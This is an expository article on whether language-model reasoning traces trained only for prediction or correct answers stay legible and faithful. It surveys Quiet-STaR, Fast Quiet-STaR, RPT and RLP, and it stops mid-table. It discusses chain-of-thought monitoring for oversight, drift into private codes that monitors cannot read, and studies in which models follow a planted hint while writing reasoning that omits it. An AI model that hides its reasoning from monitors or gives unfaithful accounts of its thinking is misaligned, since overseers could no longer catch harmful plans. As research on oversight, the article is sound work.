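# Can people read the thoughts of language models that were never trained to be readable?

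## What the thoughts are, how they are trained, and what it means to read them

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Many such models now produce something before they make a prediction or give an answer. It may be a page of working in plain English, a string of odd symbols, or only numbers inside the network. Researchers call it a rationale, a trace or a thought. Developers often reward a thought only for making the next words easier to predict or leading to a correct final answer, without scoring whether a person could follow it. Since 2024, researchers have studied whether people can still read such thoughts, using models of quite different designs.

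### Tokens, predictions and rewards

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert (2025) writes the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, adjusts the network so that human writing gets a high probability.

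Products of thousands of small numbers are unwieldy, so practitioners take logarithms and add them. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token the model gave a probability of 0.10 has a log-probability of about −2.30, which rises to about −0.92 if the probability is 0.40. The training loss is the negative of the log-probability, so a lower loss means better prediction.

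A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state, and the model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token. Hidden states can hold much more information than the one token the model outputs, but no dictionary exists that gives their meanings.

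A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as text, one token at a time. For example, a model computing 17 × 6 + 9 can first write "17 × 6 = 102" and then use the 102 in the addition. Some newer models do this intermediate work in hidden states without writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to improve thoughts. The model, called the policy, makes several attempts at a task. Each attempt gets a score, called the reward, and an update to the model makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. For a maths problem, a program may check the final answer and give 1 or 0. In outcome-only training, the score depends on the result, not on how the thought reads. The reward can also come from prediction. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) scored thoughts by how likely they made the true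 next words of a web page. Either way, the update changes the probability of the thought's own tokens, although nobody has marked those tokens as good or bad. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this process as, in effect, a search for the thoughts most useful for getting a high reward.

### Four questions about a thought

People who call a thought "readable" or "transparent" may have any of four properties in mind:

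- Legibility: can a person follow the text?
- Informativeness: how much does the thought improve prediction of what follows it?
- Causal reliance: how far does the model's output change when somebody alters or removes the thought?
- Faithfulness: does the thought describe the computation that produced the output?

The answers can differ for the same thought. Suppose a multiple-choice question in biology opens with the remark "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." Without the remark, the model answers C. With it, the model writes a clear paragraph of biology in favour of B, never mentions the professor, and answers B. The paragraph is legible. It is also informative, at least to a reader who has not seen the remark and would now bet on B. To test whether the model relied on the paragraph, an experimenter replaces it with three dots and lets the model answer again. If the answer is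 still B, the model did not need the paragraph. The paragraph is not faithful, because it leaves out the remark that changed the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small open models, using the professor's remark and two less obtrusive kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the thoughts did not mention it. Replacing the thoughts that omitted the hint with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so in these cases the model had relied on a thought that left out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that such a thought may be incomplete without being false, since any short text must leave out most of what happens in a network. When they sampled repeatedly, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's remark at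 least once in sixteen tries, but extra samples made little difference with the other hints. A mention in one sample is weak evidence about the other fifteen, so the result supports their interpretation for some omissions but doesn't settle the rest.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, formalize the same distinctions. Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. A thought is sufficient if the uncertainty about the answer given the thought, H(A | C), is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing once the thought is known, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. It is necessary if changing C changes A. Sufficiency is close to informativeness, and necessity is causal reliance. Jia and colleagues point out that the three properties are logically independent, and they require all of them for faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) uses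 a similarly strict definition. The steps of a faithful thought must matter causally, and the thought must disclose every critical cause of the conclusion, but it need not match the internal computation one to one.

Tests of reliance are the easiest to run. *The Reliance Hypothesis (2026)* lists the common ones, which cut the thought short, replace it with filler, or add mistakes, then check whether the answer or the model's confidence changes. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables (2025)* reports that when experimenters changed a single intermediate number in a thought, the later steps and the final answer changed to match in many cases. But a reliance score is a poor measure of faithfulness. Jia and colleagues compared a model that admitted to following a hint in 89.4% of cases with one that did so in 54.3%, and a measure based on hiding the thought from the model ranked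 the second model higher.

Legibility is an equally poor guide to which parts of a thought affect the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) describe a geometry solution in which the model doubts itself in two similar-looking steps, once over whether it misread the problem and once over whether it misplaced a point. They restarted the model many times from before and after each step and counted how often it reached its original answer. The doubt about misreading the problem had no effect, but the doubt about the point raised the share from about 52% to about 94%, because it uncovered a sign error. When other language models were asked to identify the steps that mattered from the text alone, they did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best accuracy possible given the noise in the measurements.

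What a thought means to a human reader may even have little to do with how much it helps the model. *Beyond Semantics (2025)* reports on models that learned planning from swapped traces, where a problem came with the working for a different problem. Models trained on fully swapped traces planned as accurately as models trained on the right traces, and sometimes more accurately. But in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces (2026)*, a model that learned grade-school maths from swapped traces fell sharply behind as problems needed more operations, so the content of a trace seems to matter more when there is more to compute.

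### Why the objective contains no term for readability

Suppose a model assigns the true next word of a text a probability of 0.10. After the model produces a helpful thought in English, the probability is 0.40. The thought raises the word's log probability by ln 0.40 − ln 0.10 = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

A code book could pair every word with a different word, one to one, for use only in thoughts. "Distance" might become "lantern" and "divide" might become "Tuesday". A second model would write "lantern" with the same probability that the first writes "distance", and inside a thought it would process "lantern" as the first processes "distance". The next word would still get probability 0.40, and the gain would still be 1.39 nats. The same holds at every position in every text, so the two models would have identical losses. Under outcome-only training, they would also give identical answers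 and receive identical rewards. Informativeness and causal reliance would be the same for both, and so would faithfulness for a reader who has the code book. The only property lost would be legibility, which no part of the objective measures.

The argument works only if the second model uses the code just as well as the first uses English. That is possible in principle, but a language model normally has one table of representations for all its text, so the second model would have to learn to treat "lantern" one way in ordinary text and another way in its thoughts.

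Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) show in *Thinking Without Words* that a language model can learn to think in such a code. They gave models a reserved vocabulary of new tokens, named only by letters, and made them reason in those tokens alone. The models performed comparably to models using ordinary chains of thought on mathematics, instruction-following and questions that combine several facts, with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. Because the new tokens started with random representations and meant nothing to the model, the researchers had to use English to teach the model to use them. During a warm-up stage, the model saw an English chain of thought followed by the abstract tokens. A mask kept the answer from drawing directly on the English, so any information it needed from there had to pass through the abstract tokens. Later stages removed the English, and reinforcement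 learning came last.

*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) tests what reward does when no human language is present at the start. One network, the speaker, sees a few examples of a rule that transforms coloured grids and sends eight symbols from an alphabet of thirty-two. A second network, the listener, sees only the symbols and a new grid, and must apply the rule. The symbols have no assigned meaning, and the speaker learns only from the listener's success. The networks developed a working code, with which the listener reproduced 15.8% of new three-step transformations exactly, against 19.2% when the speaker could send unrestricted numbers. When Capone substituted a message from another round, the share of correct grid cells on unseen two-step rules fell from 0.81 to 0.36, so the symbols did carry the rule. The result depended on the order in which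 the rules were taught. When they were all introduced at once, the speaker ended up sending nearly the same message whatever it saw, and accuracy was 2.3%. These are small networks and toy puzzles, but they confirm that rewarding usefulness does not by itself lead networks to use human words.

### Why the starting point still matters

Unlike Capone's speaker, a pretrained language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so when reinforcement learning begins, its attempts often contain readable thoughts and rarely coded ones. Simple policy-gradient training, the basic form of reinforcement learning for such models, favors the readable thoughts because they start out more common.

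The model assigns each option a raw score, or logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows that the expected change in an option's logit in one step is the step size times p × (r − mean r), where p is the option's current probability, r is its reward, and mean r is the average reward over all options, weighted by probability. Here, each option is a complete thought. If a readable thought has probability 0.10, an equally useful coded thought has probability 0.001, and both earn reward 1 while all other thoughts earn 0, the average reward is 0.101.

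| Thought | Starting probability | Reward | Expected logit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 × 0.899 ≈ 0.0899 |
| Coded, equally useful | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 × 0.899 ≈ 0.0009 |
| All others together | 0.899 | 0 | 0.899 × (−0.101) ≈ −0.0908 |

The readable thought gets a push a hundred times larger than the other thought does, although both earn the same reward. With a step size of 1, the odds in favor of the readable thought rise from 100:1 to about 109:1.

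These are averages over many draws. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods (2025)* points out that a rare option moves more than a common one when the model samples it, because the change is proportional to 1 − p. That factor is 0.999 for the coded thought and 0.90 for the readable one, a small difference compared with the hundredfold gap in how often the model samples them. In 32 attempts at a problem, the model has about a 97% chance of producing the readable thought at least once and about a 3% chance of producing the coded one.

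*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about where training ends. It proves that, in a simplified setting with a yes-or-no reward, policy-gradient training settles on the fully rewarded policy closest to the starting model. Closeness here means KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The argument treats each step as keeping the rewarded samples and discarding the rest, which leaves the ratio between two rewarded thoughts unchanged. In the example above, the model would end with about 99% readable thoughts and 1% coded ones. The theorem doesn't need an explicit KL penalty, which discourages training from moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model. Where developers add one, it pushes training in the same direction.

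Experiments with real models show a related pattern. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a model to write formal proofs with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares attempts within a group. Training regularly raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct ones. The pattern reversed when the researchers gave rarer correct proofs a somewhat higher reward. They say that the GRPO objective itself does not favour likely solutions and suspect that the optimiser causes the pattern, so their finding does not directly confirm the formula above.

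That reversal points to the limit of the argument, which depends on the two thoughts being equally useful. The code might be more useful, perhaps because it is shorter and the training penalises length. One of the examples in Mei and colleagues fits this case. Three options earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and start at probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. If the first is a slightly better code and the second is readable English, the initial pushes are about 0.009 and 0.038, so English at first grows more than four times as fast. But Mei and colleagues also prove that training with exact gradients converges on the best option from any starting point, so in that setting a head start for English only delays the better code. When training uses a finite number of samples, the code may never turn up often enough for the training to find it.

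A model can also develop a code gradually through semantic drift, a change during training in what it uses a word to mean. Each small step can be likely given the one before, and if the new usage works as well as the old, the reward does not correct it. OpenAI lists random drift from noisy updates as one way reinforcement learning might make thoughts harder to use for oversight. In two of its large training runs, it found no material decline in monitorability, the ability of an observer to predict properties of a model's behaviour, and some improvement early on. The evidence is limited because there were only two runs and an observer can predict a good deal from text that is not fully legible, but the result is what we would expect if the starting point holds for a long time.

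### Why people want readable thoughts

The main reason for wanting legible thoughts is oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by 41 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes, argues that a person or a second model can read a chain of thought and flag harmful plans before anyone acts on the output. In a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the network processes a token, and it can return to the early layers only through a token that the model has written. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues concede that this does not make the text intelligible, since a model could give its tokens meanings that nobody can decode. For intelligibility, they rely on what they call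 a "natural language prior", the habit of using words as people do, which models acquire in pretraining. Reading thoughts has already helped researchers notice misbehaviour and find faults in their own tests, but the paper calls the opportunity fragile. Much larger amounts of outcome-only training could weaken this habit until it disappears, direct training of thoughts to look acceptable could make them less faithful, and latent reasoning could remove the text altogether. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well the thoughts of new models can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them in training and release decisions.

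## Quiet-STaR: thoughts rewarded for predicting web text

Quiet-STaR is a training method from 2024 in which a language model writes a short thought after every token of a web page and uses it to predict the words that follow. Zelikman and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, it is the first work to train a model to reason from text in general instead of from collections of problems. The thoughts consist of ordinary tokens, so a person can print and try to follow them, but the reward depends only on the prediction.

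### The method it grew out of

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with a large set of questions with known answers and a few worked examples, ten for the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA. Their model, GPT-J, read the examples, then wrote a rationale and an answer for each question. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rationales that led to correct answers and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer, asked for a rationale leading to that answer, and trained on the rationale as if the model had written it without the hint. GPT-J scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA after this training, about the same as a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

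STaR did not reward clarity either, but two of its features probably kept the rationales close to human writing. The model had worked examples of rationales to follow, and each round of fine-tuning started from the original pretrained model. A change in how the model used a word could therefore carry over only through the rationales it had written, not through its weights. With hints, however, the model wrote readable justifications for answers it had already seen, and these might not describe how it would reach those answers alone.

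Quiet-STaR uses no questions, worked examples or restarts, so the pretrained model is the main thing keeping its thoughts in readable language.

### How a thought earns its reward

Training takes a random stretch of 256 tokens from a web page. After each token, the model writes a thought of fixed length, say 12 tokens. Writing these one token at a time would take 256 × 12 = 3,072 passes through the network. Zelikman and colleagues avoid this because a single pass predicts the next token at every position. Given a start-of-text marker and the words "the cat sat", the model might sample "yes", "orange", "saw" and "down". Each word is a possible continuation of the text before its position, so "orange" could follow "the", and "down" could follow "the cat sat". Each becomes the first token of a separate thought.

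The method keeps the thoughts separate with an attention mask, a table that sets which other tokens each token can draw on. A thought token can draw on the web text before its thought and on earlier tokens of the same thought, but not on any other thought. Each further pass then adds one token to each of the 256 thoughts, so about 12 larger passes replace the 3,072. A reader therefore gets 256 separate thoughts, none of which can continue another.

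Two special tokens mark where a thought starts and ends. The model learns a representation for each, starting from that of a dash, because writers often use a dash for a pause or an aside. To speed up this learning, the researchers multiplied the training signal for the two tokens by 100.

Pretraining text isn't interrupted by thoughts, so inserting them makes the model's predictions worse at first. The model therefore makes two predictions at each position, one with the thought and one without. A small network called the mixing head takes as input the hidden state at the end of the thought and the hidden state of the text token before the thought, and outputs a weight w. The final score of each candidate token is (1 − w) times its score without the thought plus w times its score with the thought. When w is near 0, the thought has little effect on the prediction.

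The reward covers several of the true tokens after the thought, often four or eight, because Zelikman and colleagues wanted it to depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of the passage that follows. The training program feeds in the real text regardless of what the model would have guessed, and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. It samples more than one thought at each position, and a thought's reward is the log-likelihood of the true text after that thought minus the average for all the thoughts sampled there.

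Suppose a page reads "Two angles of a triangle measure 50 and 60 degrees, so the third measures" and continues with "70 degrees". The model samples two thoughts, and the reward is based on the next two tokens. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities are those after mixing.

| Thought | Probability of "70" | Probability of "degrees" after "70" | Log-likelihood of both | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
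| "180 − 110 is" | 0.60 | 0.50 | ln 0.30 ≈ −1.204 | +0.805 |
| "the other angle of it" | 0.12 | 0.50 | ln 0.06 ≈ −2.813 | −0.805 |

The average log-likelihood is about −2.009, and each thought's reward is its log-likelihood minus this average. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, then raises the probability of every token in the first thought in proportion to its reward of 0.805. It would also lower the probability of the second thought, but Zelikman and colleagues dropped negative rewards because training was more stable without them. They concede that this may introduce some bias. A thought's wording affects its reward only through the probabilities in the table, so a thought written in code with the same effect on them would earn the same reward.

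This reward compares thoughts with one another rather than with no thought. If the model would have given "70 degrees" a probability of 0.40 without any thought, both thoughts in the table would make the prediction worse, but the first would still receive a reward of 0.805. Zelikman and colleagues also tried rewarding a thought for how much it improved the prediction over having no thought. This worked well, but comparing several thoughts raised accuracy further, by roughly 0.5 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and 3 points on CommonsenseQA. A later method, *RLP* (2025), went back to comparing thoughts with no thought.

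Besides the reward, Quiet-STaR keeps an ordinary prediction loss on the web text, so the same weights are trained on human sentences while the model learns to write thoughts. This should help keep the thoughts close to normal usage, although the loss wasn't added to make them readable.

### What the thoughts did for prediction

Zelikman and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. They trained it mainly on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, and in a second experiment on C4, a broader sample of the web. Then they tested how well it answered questions without writing out any working and without training on the tests. They measured the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, given that it answered at all.

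| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 5.9% | 36.3% |
| Quiet-STaR on C4 | 8.1% | 42.6% |
| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9% | 47.2% |

The gains grew with the length of the thoughts. They were also much larger than the gains other researchers had reported for a single pause token with no content, although that work used a different set-up.

The thoughts barely improved prediction when averaged over all the tokens of a web page. Most tokens are easy, and a good model hardly needs a thought to complete "the person is run-". The improvement came from a small share of hard tokens. On inspection, these were often places where it helps to recall something, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

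Because of that distribution, a thought picked at random from a page probably doesn't help predict the text. Where no thought can help, all the sampled thoughts give the true text nearly the same log-likelihood, so their rewards are close to zero and do little to shape their content. Their style comes from pretraining, plus any habits the model has acquired from the few thoughts that earned a reward.

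The silent thoughts also improved the model's written reasoning. The researchers took the most common answer from eight written solutions to each of 128 GSM8K problems, and accuracy rose from 40.6% to 47.7% when the model thought before each token. Zelikman and colleagues also show how three models each solved one problem five times. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The base model gets one of its five solutions right, and so does a model trained on the same web pages without thoughts. The Quiet-STaR model gets four right, mostly in short, orderly lines, and in the fifth it repeats the same line until it stops. In one of the correct solutions, it first adds 3, 4 and 16 to get 23 and writes that all 16 eggs go to market, then subtracts properly and reaches $18. The paper doesn't print the hidden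 thoughts beside any of these solutions, so a reader sees only part of the text that the model produced while reaching its answer.

### Reading the published thoughts

Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly pushes the model to write thoughts that people can understand. They still expect the thoughts to be at least partly understandable, because the network that writes them is the same one that learned to model human language. The training was also short, which gave the network little time to drift from human language. Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, used the same learning rate and batch size to train Mistral 7B with the method, and their 100 training steps covered only about 200,000 tokens of web text. Readable thoughts after such a short run would not show that thoughts stay readable with longer training.

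The first published example comes from a chemistry page that contains a question about what magnesium and nitrogen produce, the formula of magnesium nitride, and the start of an explanation: "As do many active metals, magnesium nitride can be". The model's thought at this point starts with a stray "1 --," and continues "so the equation of the reaction that forms magnesium nitride is", then breaks off after Mg + N₂ and an arrow. The next words on the page are "formed by heating the metal".

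Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the model recalled that making magnesium nitride starts with magnesium, which made it easier to predict that the first step is to heat magnesium. The thought is easy to follow apart from its first few characters, but their account of why it helped is less certain. The thought never mentions heat, and its half-equation repeats one already at the top of the page. It also contains the word "forms", and the next word on the page is "formed", so it may have helped just by making that word more likely. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing "forms" to "gives" in the thought, or by naming a different metal, and then measuring the probabilities of "formed" and "heating the metal" again.

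The second example is from a page about mathematical proofs. Proving that two sets are equal requires showing that each contains the other, and the page begins a sentence about these two steps with "The first of these tends to". The model's thought is "in some sense - to be the more difficult", and the page continues "trickiest for students". Zelikman and colleagues call thoughts like this near-continuations, and say that in some cases they are the most useful ones. The model has drafted the rest of the sentence in other words, and "difficult" is a good hint for "trickiest". Anyone can read this thought, but it shows only what text the model predicts, not why. If many useful thoughts are drafts of this sort, a person could understand nearly all of them and still learn little about the model's reasoning.

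In a third example, the model wrote a thought while reading a CommonsenseQA question, before it reached the answer. After "Talking to the same person about the same thing over and over again is", the thought contains two multiple-choice options, "a one-to-one correlation" and the beginning of another. The thought is legible but wrong about what comes next, since the question continues "something someone can what?" The thought reads like a fragment of a maths quiz, which would be a natural guess for a model trained on technical web pages.

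Zelikman and colleagues picked the first two examples because the thoughts had helped prediction. They did not measure what share of the thoughts a person could follow. In a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, *[PAPERS] Quiet-STaR*, one reader suggested that the team print a full page or more of output with every thought left in, to help people avoid misunderstanding the work. This would also correct for selection by including the many thoughts written before easy tokens. Zelikman released the weights of a version with eight-token thoughts, *quietstar 8 ahead*, so other researchers can sample thoughts at random and have people rate them.

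Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RATIONALYST*, compared rationales from their own method and Quiet-STaR on the same competition maths problems, and found their own easier for people to understand. They attribute this to Quiet-STaR's reward, which favours accurate predictions without prioritising human understanding, and so might encourage shortcuts. This is weak evidence, because they judged their own method by eye and give neither a rate nor examples of the Quiet-STaR thoughts.

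Their own method also selects thoughts for usefulness. They showed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, some examples of clear rationales and asked it to add similar ones to existing text. They kept only the rationales that made the following text easier to predict, and trained a new model to write rationales like those. So selecting for usefulness left readable thoughts when the writer started with clear examples to imitate, much as in STaR. The writer and the length of the thoughts also differed from Quiet-STaR's, so the reward may not explain the gap that Jiang and colleagues saw.

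Their filter also shows that readable thoughts seldom help prediction. It kept any rationale that improved prediction, yet only 2.9% passed on ordinary web pages, compared with 29.8% on question-and-answer pages from StackExchange. Jiang and colleagues reviewed the rejected rationales by hand and found that most described the preceding text and did not guide the reasoning that followed. A model trained to use the rationales might benefit from more of them, since the model that scored them had no such training and Quiet-STaR's thoughts also hurt prediction at first. Still, a method that rewards only prediction will often give no reward for a sensible English remark.

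### Clues from the designs that failed

The appendices of the Quiet-STaR paper report several variations on the method, some of which are more directly relevant to readability than the main results.

One variation rewarded thoughts for helping to predict more than one upcoming token, which raised accuracy by 0.3 points on GSM8K and 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA. With 12-token thoughts, going beyond two tokens brought no further gain. Yet Zelikman and colleagues had the impression that thoughts became more coherent as the reward covered more tokens. This may be because a bare hint can be enough to predict one word, while a thought that helps predict a whole phrase has to contain more of the phrase's meaning. If the impression is right, developers could make thoughts more legible without changing accuracy scores. Zelikman and colleagues did not measure coherence, and they say the observation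 calls for more specific evaluations of the quality of the generated text.

In another variation, Zelikman and colleagues added extra layers, first simple and then more complex ones, so that the model could turn its hidden states into thoughts in one way and into predictions in another. The layers initially had no effect, so the thoughts started out resembling the model's normal writing. In every case, training became unstable and the model failed to learn.

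Quiet-STaR traces the instability to a circular dependence. A thought is useful only if the model knows how to use it, and the model learns this from the thoughts it has written so far. If the mixing weight is 0, even a thought that makes the next word certain earns no reward. More machinery between the thought and the prediction made the problem worse, so the researchers removed as much of it as they could and let the language model write the thoughts with its ordinary output layer. They did this for stability, but it also tied the thoughts more closely to ordinary language.

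A model drifting toward a private code would face the same difficulty, since it would have to learn to write the code and to use it at the same time. Capone's speaker and listener networks did this, but only when they encountered the rules in a suitable order. The failed designs suggest that a code is hard to reach from scratch under this kind of training, but they provide little evidence about slow drift in a model that already uses its thoughts well.

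Zelikman and colleagues also removed the mixing head, so the model had to predict only from what it computed after a thought. The model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, because it could already predict the page well without them and the new thoughts were mostly a distraction. Its scores on the question-answering tests did not improve. This happened without any pressure on the wording of the thoughts to change, so a person could have gone on reading fluent thoughts after they had stopped having any effect.

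The mixing head's weight w gives a reader some help with this problem. If w is 0 at some position, the thought there did not affect the next word. A high w doesn't establish that the thought had an effect, since the prediction may be the same with or without it. Comparing the two predictions directly would be a better check, and Quiet-STaR already computes both. Zelikman and colleagues use this comparison to show where thoughts help, marking each token of a sample page by how much easier or harder the thought made it to predict. They do not use it to test whether the influential thoughts are more or less readable than the rest.

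Zelikman and colleagues write that it is impossible to know whether the reasoning a model expresses in words accurately represents its internal processing. They add that the method has no safeguards against harmful or biased reasoning that is useful to the model, and that it is unclear what the thoughts are good for beyond improving prediction.

### Scores that rise and then fall

In several of the training runs, accuracy on the question-answering tests rose and then declined. Zelikman and colleagues think this happened because they were not training on those tests, "so the roles of the thought tokens may change over time". When Huang and colleagues trained Quiet-STaR for 150 steps, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell, peaking around step 100.

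If the guess is right, this is an early sign that rewarding thoughts for prediction changes their function. The change could be semantic drift or a change of content, for example from facts that help with word problems to phrases that help with the wording of web pages. But the thoughts may not be responsible, since further training on web text can erode a model's other skills. Researchers could test this by saving the model at steps 100 and 150 and having each version make predictions from the other's thoughts. If the later version predicted better from the earlier version's thoughts than from its own, the content of the thoughts would have got worse. If each version predicted best from its own thoughts, the two would have come to use thoughts differently, and a person who had learned to interpret the earlier version's thoughts could misread the later version's.

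### Shorter thoughts, then none

Quiet-STaR is slow. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Mistral 7B took 0.738 seconds to produce its first token with 16-token thoughts, compared with 0.028 seconds without thoughts. Training directly with shorter thoughts saved time but lost much of the benefit. Huang and colleagues therefore shortened the thoughts in stages, from 16 tokens to 12 and then to 8, starting each stage from the previous stage's model.

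In the last stage, a copy of the model that used 8-token thoughts learned to predict the next word without them. The reward at each token was the thinking model's loss minus the copy's, so it was positive when the copy predicted the true word better. The accuracies below are averages over GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and two other tests of common sense.

| Model | Thought tokens | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
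|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | none | 32.0% | 48.7% |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 39.2% | 57.5% |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 34.5% | 49.3% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 41.7% | 53.5% |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, thoughts removed | none | 41.0% | 54.4% |

Huang and colleagues print a few thoughts that the two 8-token versions of Mistral generated on a math word problem. The task is to find how many bolts of fiber a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. The model trained in stages generates "1/2." after the word "half", "1 bolt. How" after "fiber", and "2 + 1" just before the answer. The model trained directly on 8-token thoughts generates "1 1", then "1 1/", and "Q: The" before the answer. Huang and colleagues call these thoughts relatively unstructured.

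A reader who knows the problem can follow "2 + 1", while "Q: The" looks like the start of a new question. So pressure to be brief need not make thoughts unreadable, at least if it comes gradually. But this is only one problem, at positions the researchers chose as the most informative. The model trained in stages also had more training and scored 9.8% on GSM8K, against 7.2% for the other model, so its thoughts may be clearer just because it was a better model. Even its good thoughts depend heavily on the text around them, since someone who saw "2 + 1" alone would not know what the numbers counted.

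Removing the thoughts lowered Mistral's average by only 0.7 points and raised Qwen's by 0.9. Mistral also did better without thoughts than with Quiet-STaR's original 16-token thoughts, although the 16-token version remained the best for Qwen. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model has moved the explicit thinking into its internal representations. Their control experiments give this some support. Applying the last stage directly to the pretrained model, which had never learned to write such thoughts, gave a worse result. Going straight from 16-token thoughts to none gave an average 5.2 points below that of the full sequence. So practice in writing short thoughts helped the model do without them.

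Those controls do not show that the network now performs the same steps without writing them out. The earlier training may also have taught it general habits that never depended on the thoughts, such as which kind of answer a question calls for. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether the hidden states contain the missing steps, such as the 1 bolt of white fiber, before the model answers 3. The model can still write out a chain of thought when asked, and with a majority vote over six attempts it solved 52.4% of GSM8K problems this way, compared with 43.3% for the pretrained model. When it answers directly, it writes no thoughts, even for a person who had learned to understand notes like "2 + 1".

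## RPT and RLP: thinking before each token during pretraining

Quiet-STaR's thoughts were about a dozen tokens long. Two methods from 2025 also reward thoughts for predicting ordinary text, but the model can think for thousands of tokens before a single prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (RPT), Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a model reason and then predict the next token, and they reward it only if the prediction matches the text. *RLP*, by Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, rewards a thought by how much it raises the log-probability of the true token.

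Despite their names, both methods start from models that have already been through most or all of ordinary pretraining. RPT makes the model think only before tokens that are hard for a small model to predict, and RLP only before one randomly chosen token in each document.

### Two rewards for the same thought

In RPT, the model reads the beginning of a text, writes a chain of thought and puts its guess in a box. The reward is

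r = 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the true continuation and ends where a token ends, and r = 0 otherwise.

RLP scores the true next token x, as Quiet-STaR does with the words after a thought. If c is the thought, the reward is

r = log p(x | text, c) − log p̄(x | text).

Here p is the current model, which has written the thought, and p̄ is a copy that reads the same text without thinking. After each update, the copy's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the model's current ones, so it follows the model slowly. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose this lag because a frozen copy would fall too far behind, while a copy with no lag would push the reward towards zero.

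Suppose a page reads "The highest mountain in Africa is in" and the next word is "Tanzania". The copy gives "Tanzania" a probability of 0.10. The numbers are invented. The model's guess is the word to which it gives the highest probability.

| Thought | Probability of "Tanzania" | Guess | RPT reward | RLP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is Kilimanjaro, in Tanzania" | 0.80 | Tanzania | 1 | ln 8 ≈ 2.08 |
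| "That is Kilimanjaro, near the Kenyan border" | 0.30 | Kenya | 0 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| "That is Mount Kenya" | 0.05 | Kenya | 0 | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 |

The thought about the Kenyan border is true and triples the probability of the right word, but RPT rewards it no more than the false thought about Mount Kenya. RLP gives it a reward of 1.10. Dong and colleagues also tried giving wrong guesses a partial reward equal to the probability the model had assigned to the wrong token, which reflects the model's confidence rather than how close the guess was to the truth. The results were about the same.

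Like Quiet-STaR, both methods compare each thought's reward with the average for a group of thoughts about the same token. For the three thoughts above, the average RPT reward is 0.33, so the update equally discourages both thoughts that led to "Kenya". The average RLP reward is 0.83, so the update mildly encourages the thought about the border.

The copy's log-probability is the same for every thought in a group, so subtracting the group's average removes it from RLP's update. Under the published formulas, then, neither RLP's update nor Quiet-STaR's pushes the model to do better than it would without thinking. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that when every thought makes the prediction worse, favouring the least harmful one still raises the expected reward. They also report that the copy's speed affects the results, with average scores between 38.8% and 39.5% for four settings. According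 to the formulas, it should have no effect, and a spread that small could easily be chance.

Dong and colleagues argue that a model can exploit helpfulness rewards like Quiet-STaR's by repeating the target token in its thought. The model writes its thought before it sees that token, so it would have to guess the token correctly. Still, the thought "Tanzania, Tanzania", which anyone could read but which would explain nothing, might earn as much reward as the sentence about Kilimanjaro.

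### How the models wrote before training

| | RPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3-14B-Base, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 |
| Text | 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions | Reasoning problems, academic papers, textbooks, web pages |
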